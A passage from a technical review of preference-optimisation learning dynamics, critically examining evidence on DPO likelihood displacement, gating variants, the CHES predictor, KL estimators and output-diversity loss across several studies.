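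In the sensitivity tests, Mouiche and Bahi varied the steepness of the sequence-level gate from 10 to 90, and the change in chosen responses stayed between +3.31 and +3.87. The main comparison gave +1.17 at the default steepness of 50, so runs with different settings agree more closely than two runs that should be identical. Ordinary random variation may therefore not fully explain the difference. Either the sensitivity runs all shared a random seed, or something else differed between the two sets of experiments, such as the evaluation responses.

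This problem does not change the direction of the result, since Gate-DPO beat DPO in both sets of experiments. The sequence-level gate raised the probability of chosen responses at every tested threshold from 0.05 to 0.20, and the token-level gate did so from 0.001 to 0.01. Weakening the downward push probably protected the chosen responses in this model, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

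Mouiche and Bahi also reproduced the squeezing effect in a simple softmax classifier with 50 and with 1,000 classes. This is a useful check on the mathematics, but it cannot show how strong the effect is in a language model.

### The behavioural pilot

To see whether the healthier likelihoods led to better answers, Mouiche and Bahi ran a pilot in which Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B models trained on Anthropic-HH answered 30 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. Two judges, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, were given each prompt with a reference answer and two candidate answers in random order. They had to choose the candidate closer in meaning to the reference, with no ties allowed. The gated model won more than half the time in all 32 comparisons (two judges, two models, four base methods and two gates), with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%.

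Thirty prompts are too few to establish an advantage of this size, because two equally good models would score anywhere between 33% and 67% about 95% of the time. Mouiche and Bahi ran every comparison twice, but with the same seeds, so the second run added little information. The 32 comparisons are also not independent, because they share the same prompts, both judges rated the same answers, and the two gates faced the same ungated model. A consistent lead across all 32 is therefore far weaker evidence than the same lead across 32 separate experiments.

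The percentages don't fit the description. Thirty prompts judged twice without ties make 60 decisions, so each win rate should correspond to a whole number of wins. But 52.0% of 60 is 31.2, and 68.7% is 41.2. Perhaps the number of runs was different, or the paper describes the averaging incorrectly.

The judging rule is also a problem because closeness to a reference answer is a poor measure of quality when the answers are badly broken. One prompt asked how the sea looks from a beach. The DPO model wrote that the sea was flat and then repeated "flat" more than 50 times. The gated model described how to photograph a sheet of paper and turn the image into a 3D model, and then also started repeating itself. GPT-5.4 preferred the DPO answer, which is consistent with the rule because that answer was at least about the sea, but neither answer would be useful to a user. Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge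 that both training methods often produced repetition at this scale.

LLaMA-7B has the opposite problem, because the DPO run on Anthropic-HH had changed it so little that its answers were probably close to the SFT model's, leaving little squeezing for the gate to reduce. The pilot is compatible with a real benefit from gating. Mouiche and Bahi present it as complementary evidence and leave human judgements and standard benchmarks to future work.

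### Unrelated text under SFT and DPO

Unrelated text can lose probability during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as during preference optimisation. Ren and Sutherland compared SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO) in Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in two small Qwen1.5 models. The probability of unrelated responses fell much faster during DPO than during SFT, even though DPO used a smaller learning rate.

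A smaller learning rate would normally mean slower change, so the comparison is evidence that the DPO loss itself has a strong effect on unrelated text. The comparison is not fully controlled, because DPO starts from the SFT-trained model, whose predictions are already more peaked and therefore easier to squeeze.

Ren and Sutherland also found that running off-policy DPO for too long made even the desired responses less likely. This agrees with the rise and later decline that Jian and colleagues observed.

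In the Gate-DPO experiments, Mouiche and Bahi repeat part of Ren and Sutherland's work with the same kinds of probe on the same dataset. They also find that unrelated text loses probability under DPO while the top tokens along the chosen response gain it. However, their gain is much smaller. The argmax sum rose by 5.85 log units after DPO on Pythia-410M, compared with 50 over eight epochs in the run that Ren and Sutherland describe. Differences in the model, the length of training and the responses scored could all contribute.

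They also disagree about extended SFT. Ren and Sutherland found that it slowed the loss of probability across the tracked responses and led to better answers. On Pythia-410M, Mouiche and Bahi found that it reduced the fall in the log-probability of unrelated text from 27.55 to 20.27 but didn't help the chosen responses, which fell by 12.20 log units rather than 11.90. Their two DPO baselines differ so much that the gap of 0.3 on chosen responses is meaningless, and even the gap of 7.3 on unrelated text is only slightly larger than the gap of 7.1 between the baselines. Their result therefore fails to confirm the benefit but isn't good evidence against it.

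All these measurements come from training on fixed preference data. Ren extends the theory to GRPO, an on-policy reinforcement learning method in which the training responses change at every iteration and the strength of the push varies from token to token. The falls measured under off-policy DPO should not be assumed to occur under such methods without new measurements.

### The chosen and rejected responses together

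Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, tracked the combined probability of the two responses in a pair by computing

$$\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

during training. They call the sum inside the logarithm the in-distribution probability. For Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on 1% of UltraFeedback, it declined steadily under DPO. It stayed high and stable under Bounded-DPO, their own variant, which limits the influence of the rejected response by mixing the trained model's probability for it with the reference model's.

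The measure adds little information to the two separate log-probabilities, because the logarithm of a sum of two probabilities is at most 0.7 above the logarithm of the larger one. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −150 and the rejected one −180, the logarithm of their summed probability is −150 to more than ten decimal places. A large fall therefore means that both responses are now less likely than the likelier one was at the start, which recording the two log-probabilities separately would also show.

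Cho and colleagues infer that DPO moves probability to outputs outside the training distribution, including irrelevant ones. Their measurement supports only part of this. Any probability lost by the chosen and rejected responses together does go to other outputs, but the amount is extremely small for responses of ordinary length. The measurement also doesn't show which outputs gain probability, and these could be excellent paraphrases of the chosen response. The suggestion that similar responses also lose probability is plausible, but testing it would require separate probes.

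One toy experiment measured complete distributions for a small neural network that chose among four responses to each of four prompts. Two responses per prompt belonged to no preference pair. DPO and DPOP, a variant that penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability below the reference, both failed to suppress some of these outside responses. DPOP kept the chosen response from losing probability, but for one prompt its final probability was almost the same as its initial one. The probability outside the pair was large in this experiment, but a network this small has little in common with a language model.

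The language-model run also used extreme settings. To make the dynamics easy to see, Cho and colleagues trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a hundred times the rate in the Gate-DPO experiments. They ran each configuration once. The decline under DPO shows what can happen with this loss under sustained training, but its size does not indicate how large the decline would be in a typical run of a few epochs.

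Chosen likelihood alone can make a training run look better than it is. When Cho and colleagues added an imitation term to DPO, the probability of the chosen responses rose towards 100% and that of the rejected ones fell towards zero, but the model also moved far from the reference, as measured by KL divergence. They interpret this as over-optimisation. Memorisation is the obvious explanation, given so few examples and so many epochs. Gate-DPO's +11.82 on UltraFeedback raises a similar question, but it was measured on held-out data, which makes pure memorisation less likely.

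Finding out which outputs gain probability requires scoring candidates outside the preference pair. Jian and colleagues did this in a multiplication test and found that the model's initial top answer gained probability. They do not establish whether that answer was correct, so the test does not show whether the shift was harmful.

### A larger model that handles images

The text models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the largest, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, date from 2023 and 2024. The 2026 conference paper *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, used a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which takes images as well as text. It repeats the figures from the 2025 preprint *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, so the two count as one experiment.

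They trained the model on 10,000 simple image captions, once with standard DPO and once with their own variant, and compared its output distributions on 1,000 other examples before and after training. Their main measure was total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A change in a probe's log-likelihood doesn't measure this.

| Measurement | Standard DPO | Their variant |
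|---|---|---|
| Total variation from the starting model | about 0.45 | about 0.15 |
| Probability of the top token | often above 80% | about 50–60% |
| Calibration error | rose from 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.08–0.10 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Under DPO, the model became more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. This is a more direct sign of trouble than a shift in distribution, because total variation measures only how far the distribution moved, and a model that learned a great deal would also move far from its starting point.

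These results fit the squeezing account, since probability became concentrated on the top token, but a peaked distribution can have other causes. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's predictions also dropped sharply during ordinary SFT. They call this squeezing too, but it cannot be the mechanism that Ren and Sutherland derived, because ordinary SFT does not push down a rejected response. The experiment has no probes of unrelated text, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the large falls in Pythia-410M.

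The variant that Zhang and colleagues tested multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a "cooling weight", which shrinks as the response's average log-probability per token falls. Gate-DPO's sequence-level gate works almost the same way, but it uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the exponential of that average. The cooling weight was already in the 2025 preprint, although Mouiche and Bahi believe their gate is the first of its kind. The benefit is more credible because two groups saw less concentration with nearly the same method in models of very different sizes.

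The cooling weight's contribution is less clear. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a constant, the model's score on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match human ones, fell only from 142.6 to 141.5. Skipping the special SFT stage before preference training lowered the score to 137.6. They describe that stage as keeping rejected captions from becoming too unlikely, but the penalty as written applies when those captions are too likely and lowers their probability. It is therefore unclear from the experiment which effect helped.

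## Can a damaging shift be predicted from the data or the gradients?

A mass-dynamics analysis measures likelihoods after training has changed them. Predicting which preference pairs will make their chosen responses less likely would save compute, because a developer could drop or replace those pairs before the run. Razin and colleagues derived a score for this purpose, and it works well on groups of pairs. However, the score only predicts displacement, the drop in the chosen responses' likelihood, which can be harmless.

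### The CHES score

The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score extends the analysis of "Yes", "No" and "Never" to responses of several tokens. Before predicting each token, the model produces a hidden embedding of the prompt and the response so far. Let $e_{w,t}$ be the embedding from which it predicts token $t$ of the chosen response, and $e_{l,t}$ the same for the rejected one. Adding up the embeddings along each response gives two vectors, $E_w$ and $E_l$, and the score is

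$$\text{CHES}=\langle E_w,E_l\rangle-\lVert E_w\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the embeddings along the two responses point in similar directions. The second term subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood.

The formula has the same shape as the entanglement condition, under which a DPO step lowers the chosen response when $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. If only the output vectors learn, the difference between those two quantities is

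$$\sum_{t,s}\alpha^-_{ts}\langle e_{w,t},e_{l,s}\rangle-\sum_{t,s}\alpha^+_{ts}\langle e_{w,t},e_{w,s}\rangle$$

Each $\alpha$ is the inner product of two prediction errors, where an error is the gap between the token in the response and the model's predicted probabilities. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 turns this expression into CHES. Razin and colleagues justify this step by reporting that, on average, over 69% of the coefficients are positive. The case for CHES is still mainly empirical, because up to 31% of the coefficients are not positive, and because CHES gives full weight to tokens the model predicts almost perfectly, whose errors, and therefore coefficients, are close to zero.

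Computing it takes one forward pass over the data and no gradients. DPO already needs the reference model's log-probabilities for the same responses, so a developer can collect the embeddings in the same pass.

To see how the score behaves, suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the chosen response has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 2). Then $E_w$ is (2, 2) and its squared length is 8. The first embedding depends only on the prompt, so every rejected response also starts with (1, 0).

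| Rejected response | Embeddings | $E_l$ | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 6 − 8 = −2 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 |
| Q | (1, 0) six times | (6, 0) | 12 − 8 = +4 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| R | (1, 0), (0, −2) | (1, −2) | −2 − 8 = −10 | −0.5 − 2 = −2.5 |

R points away from the chosen response and gets the lowest score. P is closer in direction to the chosen response than Q is, with a cosine of 0.95 against 0.71, but Q scores higher only because it has more tokens.

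### The length confound

Real models have the same problem. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues found that more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different responses are positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If all inner products had the same positive value $c$, the score would be

$$c\,T_w\,(T_l-T_w)$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens. A 100-token chosen response paired with a 200-token rejected one would score $10{,}000c$, and the reverse pair $-20{,}000c$, whatever the texts said. In the actual data, the rejected response is often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, and the chosen response is usually longer in low-scoring pairs.

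The length-normalised score divides each sum by its number of tokens:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}=\Big\langle \frac{E_w}{T_w},\frac{E_l}{T_l}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\frac{E_w}{T_w}\Big\rVert^2$$

When the inner products are equal, this version is zero for any pair of lengths, and in the example it ranks P above Q. Razin and colleagues used it to filter refusal data so that they would not select pairs by length.

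### The percentile experiment

To test the original score, Razin and colleagues took 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and scored them with the model they were about to train. They formed five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They ran one epoch of DPO (only 16 updates) on each subset separately and measured how the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed. They repeated each run three times.

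Razin and colleagues tested Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1B on UltraFeedback. In every model, the order of the five subsets by score exactly matched their order by displacement, which would happen by chance once in 120 attempts. The chosen responses lost a lot of probability in the highest-scoring subsets and gained some in the lowest-scoring ones. They report similar findings on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

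They also ranked the pairs by edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement, and by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither ranking grouped together the pairs that cause displacement. Chosen responses gained probability in almost all the resulting subsets, and the few falls were small.

The comparison did not include a ranking by length alone. The experiment used the score without length normalisation, so subtracting the chosen response's length from the rejected one's might have worked nearly as well. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much the embeddings add. Length may also be part of the cause, since a longer rejected response has more tokens for training to push down. The result concerns averages over 512 pairs, and a score can rank such groups perfectly but predict individual pairs poorly. Razin and colleagues leave open whether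 filtering by CHES improves general instruction-following.

When both responses are a single token, they have the same embedding, $e_x$, so CHES is $\lVert e_x\rVert^2-\lVert e_x\rVert^2=0$ for every pair. CHES would therefore not have predicted the displacement in the one-token runs. The full theorem has a separate term for the output vectors of the first tokens that differ, but CHES omits this term. This makes CHES unsuitable for data with one-token answers, such as yes-or-no questions and multiple choice.

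### Gradients during training

The lengths of the two gradients, $g_w$ and $g_l$, and their inner product are enough to predict the direction of the next step for a pair. Chen, Wu and colleagues use these three quantities to compute the disentanglement band. For DPO, the simplest check is whether $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle/\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is above 1, the threshold for displacement.

Unlike a CHES score computed before training, this check reflects the current state of the model. It also takes more compute, because it needs a separate backward pass for each response. Restricting the gradients to the output layer saves memory but ignores changes in the hidden embeddings, which one-token displacement requires. Taking the inner product of $g_w$ with the whole batch's update instead would include the effect of the other pairs, but would still cover only a single small step.

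A direct measurement avoids these approximations. After some training, a developer can rescore a fixed set of $n$ pairs and count those that moved as intended:

$$\text{share}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[h_\theta(y_w^{(i)})\ge 0\ \text{and}\ h_\theta(y_l^{(i)})\le 0\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the chosen response has not lost probability and the rejected one has not gained any, and 0 otherwise. A few extreme pairs can dominate an average but not the share of pairs that score 1. However, a fall of 0.01 log units counts the same as a fall of 50, and an untrained copy of the reference model scores 100% because none of its likelihoods have changed. The share is therefore meaningful only alongside the margin.

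### Do these signals identify the better dataset?

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test of several training signals, though not of CHES. They trained models to write code, using correct solutions from GPT-4o as the chosen responses and incorrect solutions from other models as the rejected ones. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they compared six sources of rejected solutions while keeping the prompts, chosen solutions, starting checkpoint and training settings the same. An informative signal should rank the six resulting datasets by how well the models trained on them write code.

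| Source of rejected solutions | Rejected gradient | Chosen change | Pairs moving as intended | Rejected token probability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, after SFT | 1.56 | −6.79 | 5.3% | 0.92 | 58.2% |
| The same model before SFT | 2.28 | −8.23 | 9.6% | 0.80 | 59.6% |
| 7B model | 2.16 | −8.80 | 12.3% | 0.80 | 61.6% |
| 1.5B model | 2.12 | −10.92 | 7.8% | 0.76 | 62.0% |
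| 0.5B model | 3.15 | −6.67 | 11.7% | 0.68 | 62.5% |
| 3B model | 2.83 | −10.19 | 12.5% | 0.75 | 62.6% |

The gradient column gives the length of the average rejected gradient in the final layer, measured before DPO. The token probability is the exponential of the average log-probability per token under the reference model. The last column gives the success rate over four sampled solutions per problem.

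The size of the average gradient identifies the worst dataset. This is expected because the gradients of the log-probability average to zero over responses that a model samples from itself, so the model's own solutions should give a weak average gradient. But gradient size doesn't rank the other datasets correctly, since the second-worst has a larger average gradient than two of the better ones.

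The average change in the chosen responses is not a useful predictor either, since they fell by almost the same amount in the worst dataset and the second best. The share of pairs moving as intended is somewhat better, correlating at about 0.76 with the success rate. But with six datasets, this correlation could be chance, and it drops to about 0.5 if the model writes one solution per problem by greedy decoding. Cai and colleagues conclude that none of their training diagnostics, including the final reward margin, consistently separates the better sources from the worse ones.

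In the best run, 87.5% of pairs failed to move as intended, and the chosen solutions lost about ten log units of probability on average. Yet the model solved 62.6% of the problems, compared with 60.2% before DPO and 60.9% after further SFT on the same chosen solutions. A displacement alarm would have flagged all six runs, including the four that improved the model. Those four probably improved it despite the displacement because a programming problem has many correct solutions, so the GPT-4o solution can become less likely without making correct solutions less likely overall.

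Raising the share did not reliably improve the success rate. Cai and colleagues applied the reward calibration method of Chen, Wu and colleagues to three of the datasets. With rejected solutions from the 3B model, calibration raised the share from 12.5% to 18.6%, but the success rate with greedy decoding stayed at 64.34%. With the model's own solutions after SFT, calibration lowered the share from 5.3% to 1.0% and the success rate from 63.3% to 62.2%.

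### Valley statistics

Another group of signals looks for rejected responses in low-probability valleys. Mouiche and Bahi control their gates with two such statistics, the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities $p_t$ and their tenth percentile:

$$s_{\text{seq}}=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big),\qquad s_{\text{tok}}=Q_{0.10}\big(p_1,\dots,p_T\big)$$

Training already computes all the token probabilities, so logging both statistics adds almost no computation. The gates' default thresholds are 0.10 for the geometric mean and 0.005 for the percentile.

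An average can hide the very tokens that cause squeezing, as four invented responses of 100 tokens each show:

| Token probabilities | Geometric mean | Tenth percentile | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 95 at 0.6, 5 at one in a million | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0.000001 |
| 88 at 0.6, 12 at one in a million | 0.12 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| all 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The top two responses have nearly the same geometric mean, but one has no unlikely tokens and the other has five very unlikely ones. The tenth percentile also misses those five, because they make up less than a tenth of the response. With twelve such tokens, the percentile drops to one in a million while the geometric mean stays above its threshold. The last response, which has moderately unusual wording throughout, is below the geometric mean's threshold but well above the percentile's. Logging the minimum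 token probability, or the number of tokens below a fixed probability, would catch the five-token case that both statistics miss.

Squeezing also requires a peaked distribution, so it makes sense to record the probability of the most likely token at each position where the rejected token is very unlikely.

The thresholds do not transfer well between settings. Mouiche and Bahi tried a sequence threshold of 0.03 after extended SFT, without tuning it for each model. On Pythia-410M, the gate hardly activated, and the chosen responses still lost 5.42 log units.

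The code experiments also show that less likely rejected responses can produce a better model. Across the six datasets, the success rate generally rose as the rejected solutions became less likely (its correlation with their average log-probability per token was −0.87). To check whether likelihood itself mattered, Cai and colleagues sampled eight incorrect solutions per prompt from the same source and selected either less likely or more likely ones, matched on the fraction of unit tests passed and, roughly, on length. The less likely solutions produced the better model for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 percentage points.

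This doesn't contradict the valley account, because typical token probabilities in these datasets were between 0.68 and 0.92, far above the gate's threshold. The benefit must also have a limit. When Cai and colleagues used gibberish as the rejected responses, training lowered its probability more than that of real code, but the model solved 60.92% of the problems, practically the same as the 60.89% after further SFT alone. A valley statistic can flag rejected responses that are probably too unlikely for the model to learn much from, but a higher value is not always better.

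### Predicting which outputs gain

None of these signals shows whether the outputs that gain probability are good or bad, so they cannot distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how fast any other response gains or loses probability, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and they found it difficult to say in general which kinds of response will gain.

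Prediction is easier for a response $z$ that the developer can specify in advance. To first order, a DPO step makes $z$ more likely if the inner product $\langle g_z,\,g_w-g_l\rangle$ is positive, where $g_z$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $z$. A developer training a model to refuse dangerous requests could write a few harmful answers and compute this quantity for each, using the whole batch's update in place of $g_w-g_l$. The same calculation works for text unrelated to the preference pair, which scores computed only from the pair don't cover. It requires another backward pass for each response on the list, and it doesn't cover harmful answers missing from the list.

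## What has to be measured on the model's own outputs?

The outputs that gain the most probability may be missing from any prepared set of responses. Sampling from the trained model avoids this because each kind of output appears about as often as the model produces it, even if nobody thought of it beforehand. If a kind of output makes up 1% of the model's answers, 299 samples have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

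Researchers can list every possible output only in very small problems. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, ran DPO on a toy problem of this kind with 100 random seeds. Some of the probability moved to sequences outside the training data, but less moved there when they updated the reference model during training.

### KL divergence in two directions

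KL divergence is the standard summary of how far training has moved a model from its reference. It is a weighted average of the log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$, and its value depends on which model supplies the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,h_\theta(y)$$
$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,h_\theta(y)$$

The divergence from policy to reference (top line) is large when the trained model often writes things that the reference rarely writes. It is also the penalty in the RLHF problem from which DPO is derived. The divergence from reference to policy (bottom line) is large when the trained model has nearly stopped writing things that the reference often writes.

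Both directions separate policies A and B, which have the same margin:

| Policy | Policy to reference | Reference to policy |
|---|---|---|
| A: mostly good answers | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| B: 95% unrelated text | 2.01 | 2.81 |
| B with its last two entries swapped: 95% another good answer | 1.00 | 2.12 |

The swapped policy is excellent even though its KL divergence from the reference is several times that of policy A. A high KL is therefore a reason to look at samples, not proof of damage.

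The two directions of the divergence differ most when training removes a behaviour. Suppose the reference gives one kind of answer 1% of the time, and training lowers its log-probability by 27 while the probabilities of all other answers grow in proportion. The divergence is then 0.01 from policy to reference and 0.26 from reference to policy.

For rarer outputs, a large drop in probability barely changes the KL divergence in either direction. If an output has a reference probability of one in a million and its log-probability falls by 27 log units, it adds only about 0.00003 to the divergence from reference to policy, and practically nothing to the divergence from policy to reference. Mouiche and Bahi measured an average fall of about this size on unrelated text, so a KL near zero does not rule out the kind of suppression that probes detect.

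Responses sampled from the reference model must lose log-probability on average whenever the model changes at all, because the KL divergence from reference to policy is never negative. Gorbatovski and colleagues make this point about the average implicit reward. If the probes are the reference model's own answers, an average fall is therefore no evidence of squeezing. This doesn't apply to the dataset's chosen responses, which can all become more likely if the reference model did not write them.

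### Estimating KL from samples

To estimate the divergence from policy to reference, a developer samples responses from the trained model, computes each one's log-ratio and takes the average. For the other direction, the developer samples from the reference model and negates the average. Sampling has to use a temperature of 1, without excluding any tokens, because other temperatures sharpen or flatten the model's probabilities and excluding tokens also changes the distribution. Averaging the log-ratio over the chosen responses in a dataset gives neither divergence.

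The plain average is correct in expectation, but individual log-ratios vary so much that a small sample can even give a negative estimate. Schulman proposed a version in 2020 that cannot be negative, and many RLHF libraries use it. It adds $r-1$ to each log-ratio, where $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position of $M$ sampled responses:

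$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})}$$

Their version has the same expected value as the plain average and never a larger variance. It needs both models' full next-token distributions, but the forward passes that score the samples already compute these.

They compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. The figures are averages over 512 prompts, with the standard deviation across repetitions:

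| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 10 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact at each position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| Schulman's version | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

Schulman's version did badly because of a few rare samples, negative reviews that were likely under the reference but had become very unlikely under the trained model. When one appeared, $r$ was enormous and dominated the average. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical instability. Drawing too few of these rare samples would also lower the estimate, because the average of $r$ would then fall below its expected value of 1.

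The other two estimators are accurate here because they average over many prompts. A standard deviation of 0.16 across 512 prompts implies that samples for a single prompt typically differ by about 3.6 log units. Estimating the KL for one prompt to within a few tenths would take over a hundred samples. KL also adds up over tokens, so it tends to be higher for a model that writes longer answers and should be reported with the average answer length.

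### Token entropy and top-k probability

At position $t$ of a response, the entropy of the model's next-token prediction is

$$H_t=-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), Yang, Li and Holtzman sample 50 responses per prompt from the model, average this over them and take the exponential. The result, which they call the branching factor, is the effective number of candidates for the next token.

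An estimate that needs less compute replaces the sum over the vocabulary with the negative log-probability of the sampled token. Unlikely tokens contribute large values but seldom appear, so estimates from small samples are usually too low. Yang and colleagues compute the full sum for short responses and use the sampled-token estimate for long ones, because the two gave closer results on longer responses in their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

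In the four-output example, entropy is 1.31 for the reference, 1.09 for policy A and 0.24 for policy B. Swapping policy B's last two entries leaves its entropy at 0.24, although one version mostly writes unrelated text and the other mostly writes good answers.

Response length also affects average entropy. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a response continues, in both base and aligned models. A model that starts to write longer answers can therefore have a lower average entropy even if its predictions at each position are as spread out as before. Comparing the models from before and after training at the same positions removes most of this effect. Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor was much lower in fully aligned models than in base models, but those aligned models had gone through both SFT and preference training, so we cannot tell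 from this comparison how much DPO contributed.

The probability held by the $k$ most likely tokens is easier to interpret:

$$P_k=\sum_{v\in\text{top }k}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The total probability of the ten most likely tokens, $P_{10}$, can be measured on the same samples as entropy, but it becomes uninformative when it is close to 1. If the top token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.95 while the top ten's total rises from 0.990 to 0.999, $P_{10}$ hardly changes although the model has become nearly deterministic at that position. Recording the top token's probability, $P_1$, as well solves this. Different tokens can take the top places without changing either figure, so a developer should also record how often the most likely token has changed.

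### Diversity across repeated samples

A model can choose between many words at every step and still give the same answer each time in different wording. Diversity measures compare complete responses to the same prompt. A common one turns each of $K$ responses into an embedding vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

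$D$ is zero if all responses have the same embedding.

The most detailed measurements before and after DPO come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied the 7B models of Olmo 3, a family whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. For each of 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt, usually for 500 prompts, and removed the reasoning before computing $D$. These are some of the results:

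| Task | Instruct: after SFT → after DPO | Think: after SFT → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.282 → 0.083 | 0.090 → 0.064 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.327 → 0.158 | 0.119 → 0.074 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.276 → 0.225 | 0.240 → 0.205 |
| User requests (WildBench) | 0.129 → 0.122 | 0.160 → 0.154 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.132 → 0.071 | 0.054 → 0.061 |
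| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.105 → 0.141 | 0.061 → 0.052 |

Averaged over all 15 tasks, SFT removed 38% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct models and 62% from the Think models. DPO then removed another 23% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct models but only 4% from the Think models, or about 37% and 11% of what remained after SFT.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO had little left to remove from the Think models, which had learned from the outputs of only two teacher models. This is plausible, but the two DPO stages also used different preference pairs, and each lineage is a single training run.

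*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), by the same team, reports similar results. The team tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT, 0.24 after DPO, and 0.41 after KTO, which learns from individual ratings instead of pairs. But when the adaptation included supervised training on news summaries, diversity was 0.30 with or without DPO.

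Two studies of earlier OLMo models also found losses at the DPO stage. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts from each checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B. They ran the responses in sequence through a separate base model. Their score multiplied how hard the last response was to predict from the others by a term for plausibility. It fell at each stage, from base to SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning.

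*Mind the Gap* (2025) sampled 50 stories per prompt and, according to Karouzos and colleagues, found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO. In the Olmo 3 Instruct models, however, story diversity fell from 0.540 to 0.276 by the end of SFT, then to 0.225 after DPO. The stage with the largest loss therefore differs between training pipelines, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant gives little information about DPO's effect.

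DPO can also leave diversity almost unchanged. In one comparison in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), the average number of distinct words was 704 after SFT and 708 after DPO with $\beta=0.1$. But a reward model's score for the answers also barely changed, from 0.1633 to 0.1638, so DPO may have had little effect on this model.

Word counts and embeddings can give opposite results. From the base model to the final Think model, a length-corrected count of distinct word sequences in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding-based $D$ fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more alike in content even though their wording became more varied. The prediction-based score of Khoriaty and colleagues can be higher for incoherent text than for coherent text. In one of their tests, with Qwen2.5-3B as the reader, incoherent text in several patterns scored 0.29, while coherent text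 on several themes scored 0.19.

Differences among wrong answers also count as diversity, so Karouzos and colleagues also computed $D$ on correct responses alone for tasks with checkable answers. Over all of post-training, 83% of the drop in $D$ on IFEval, a test of following format instructions, remained among correct responses. Less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a programming test, so most of the diversity lost there came from wrong answers.

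The measured values also depend on sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which reduces variety in every model, while Khoriaty and colleagues used 1.0 but stopped each response after 100 tokens. The two studies' absolute values would not be comparable even if they used the same formula.

### Repetition, length and ordinary text

Repetition within a response is a separate problem from similarity between responses. A simple measure is the share of word sequences of length $n$ that repeat an earlier one:

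$$\text{rep}_n=1-\frac{\text{distinct sequences of length }n}{\text{all sequences of length }n}$$

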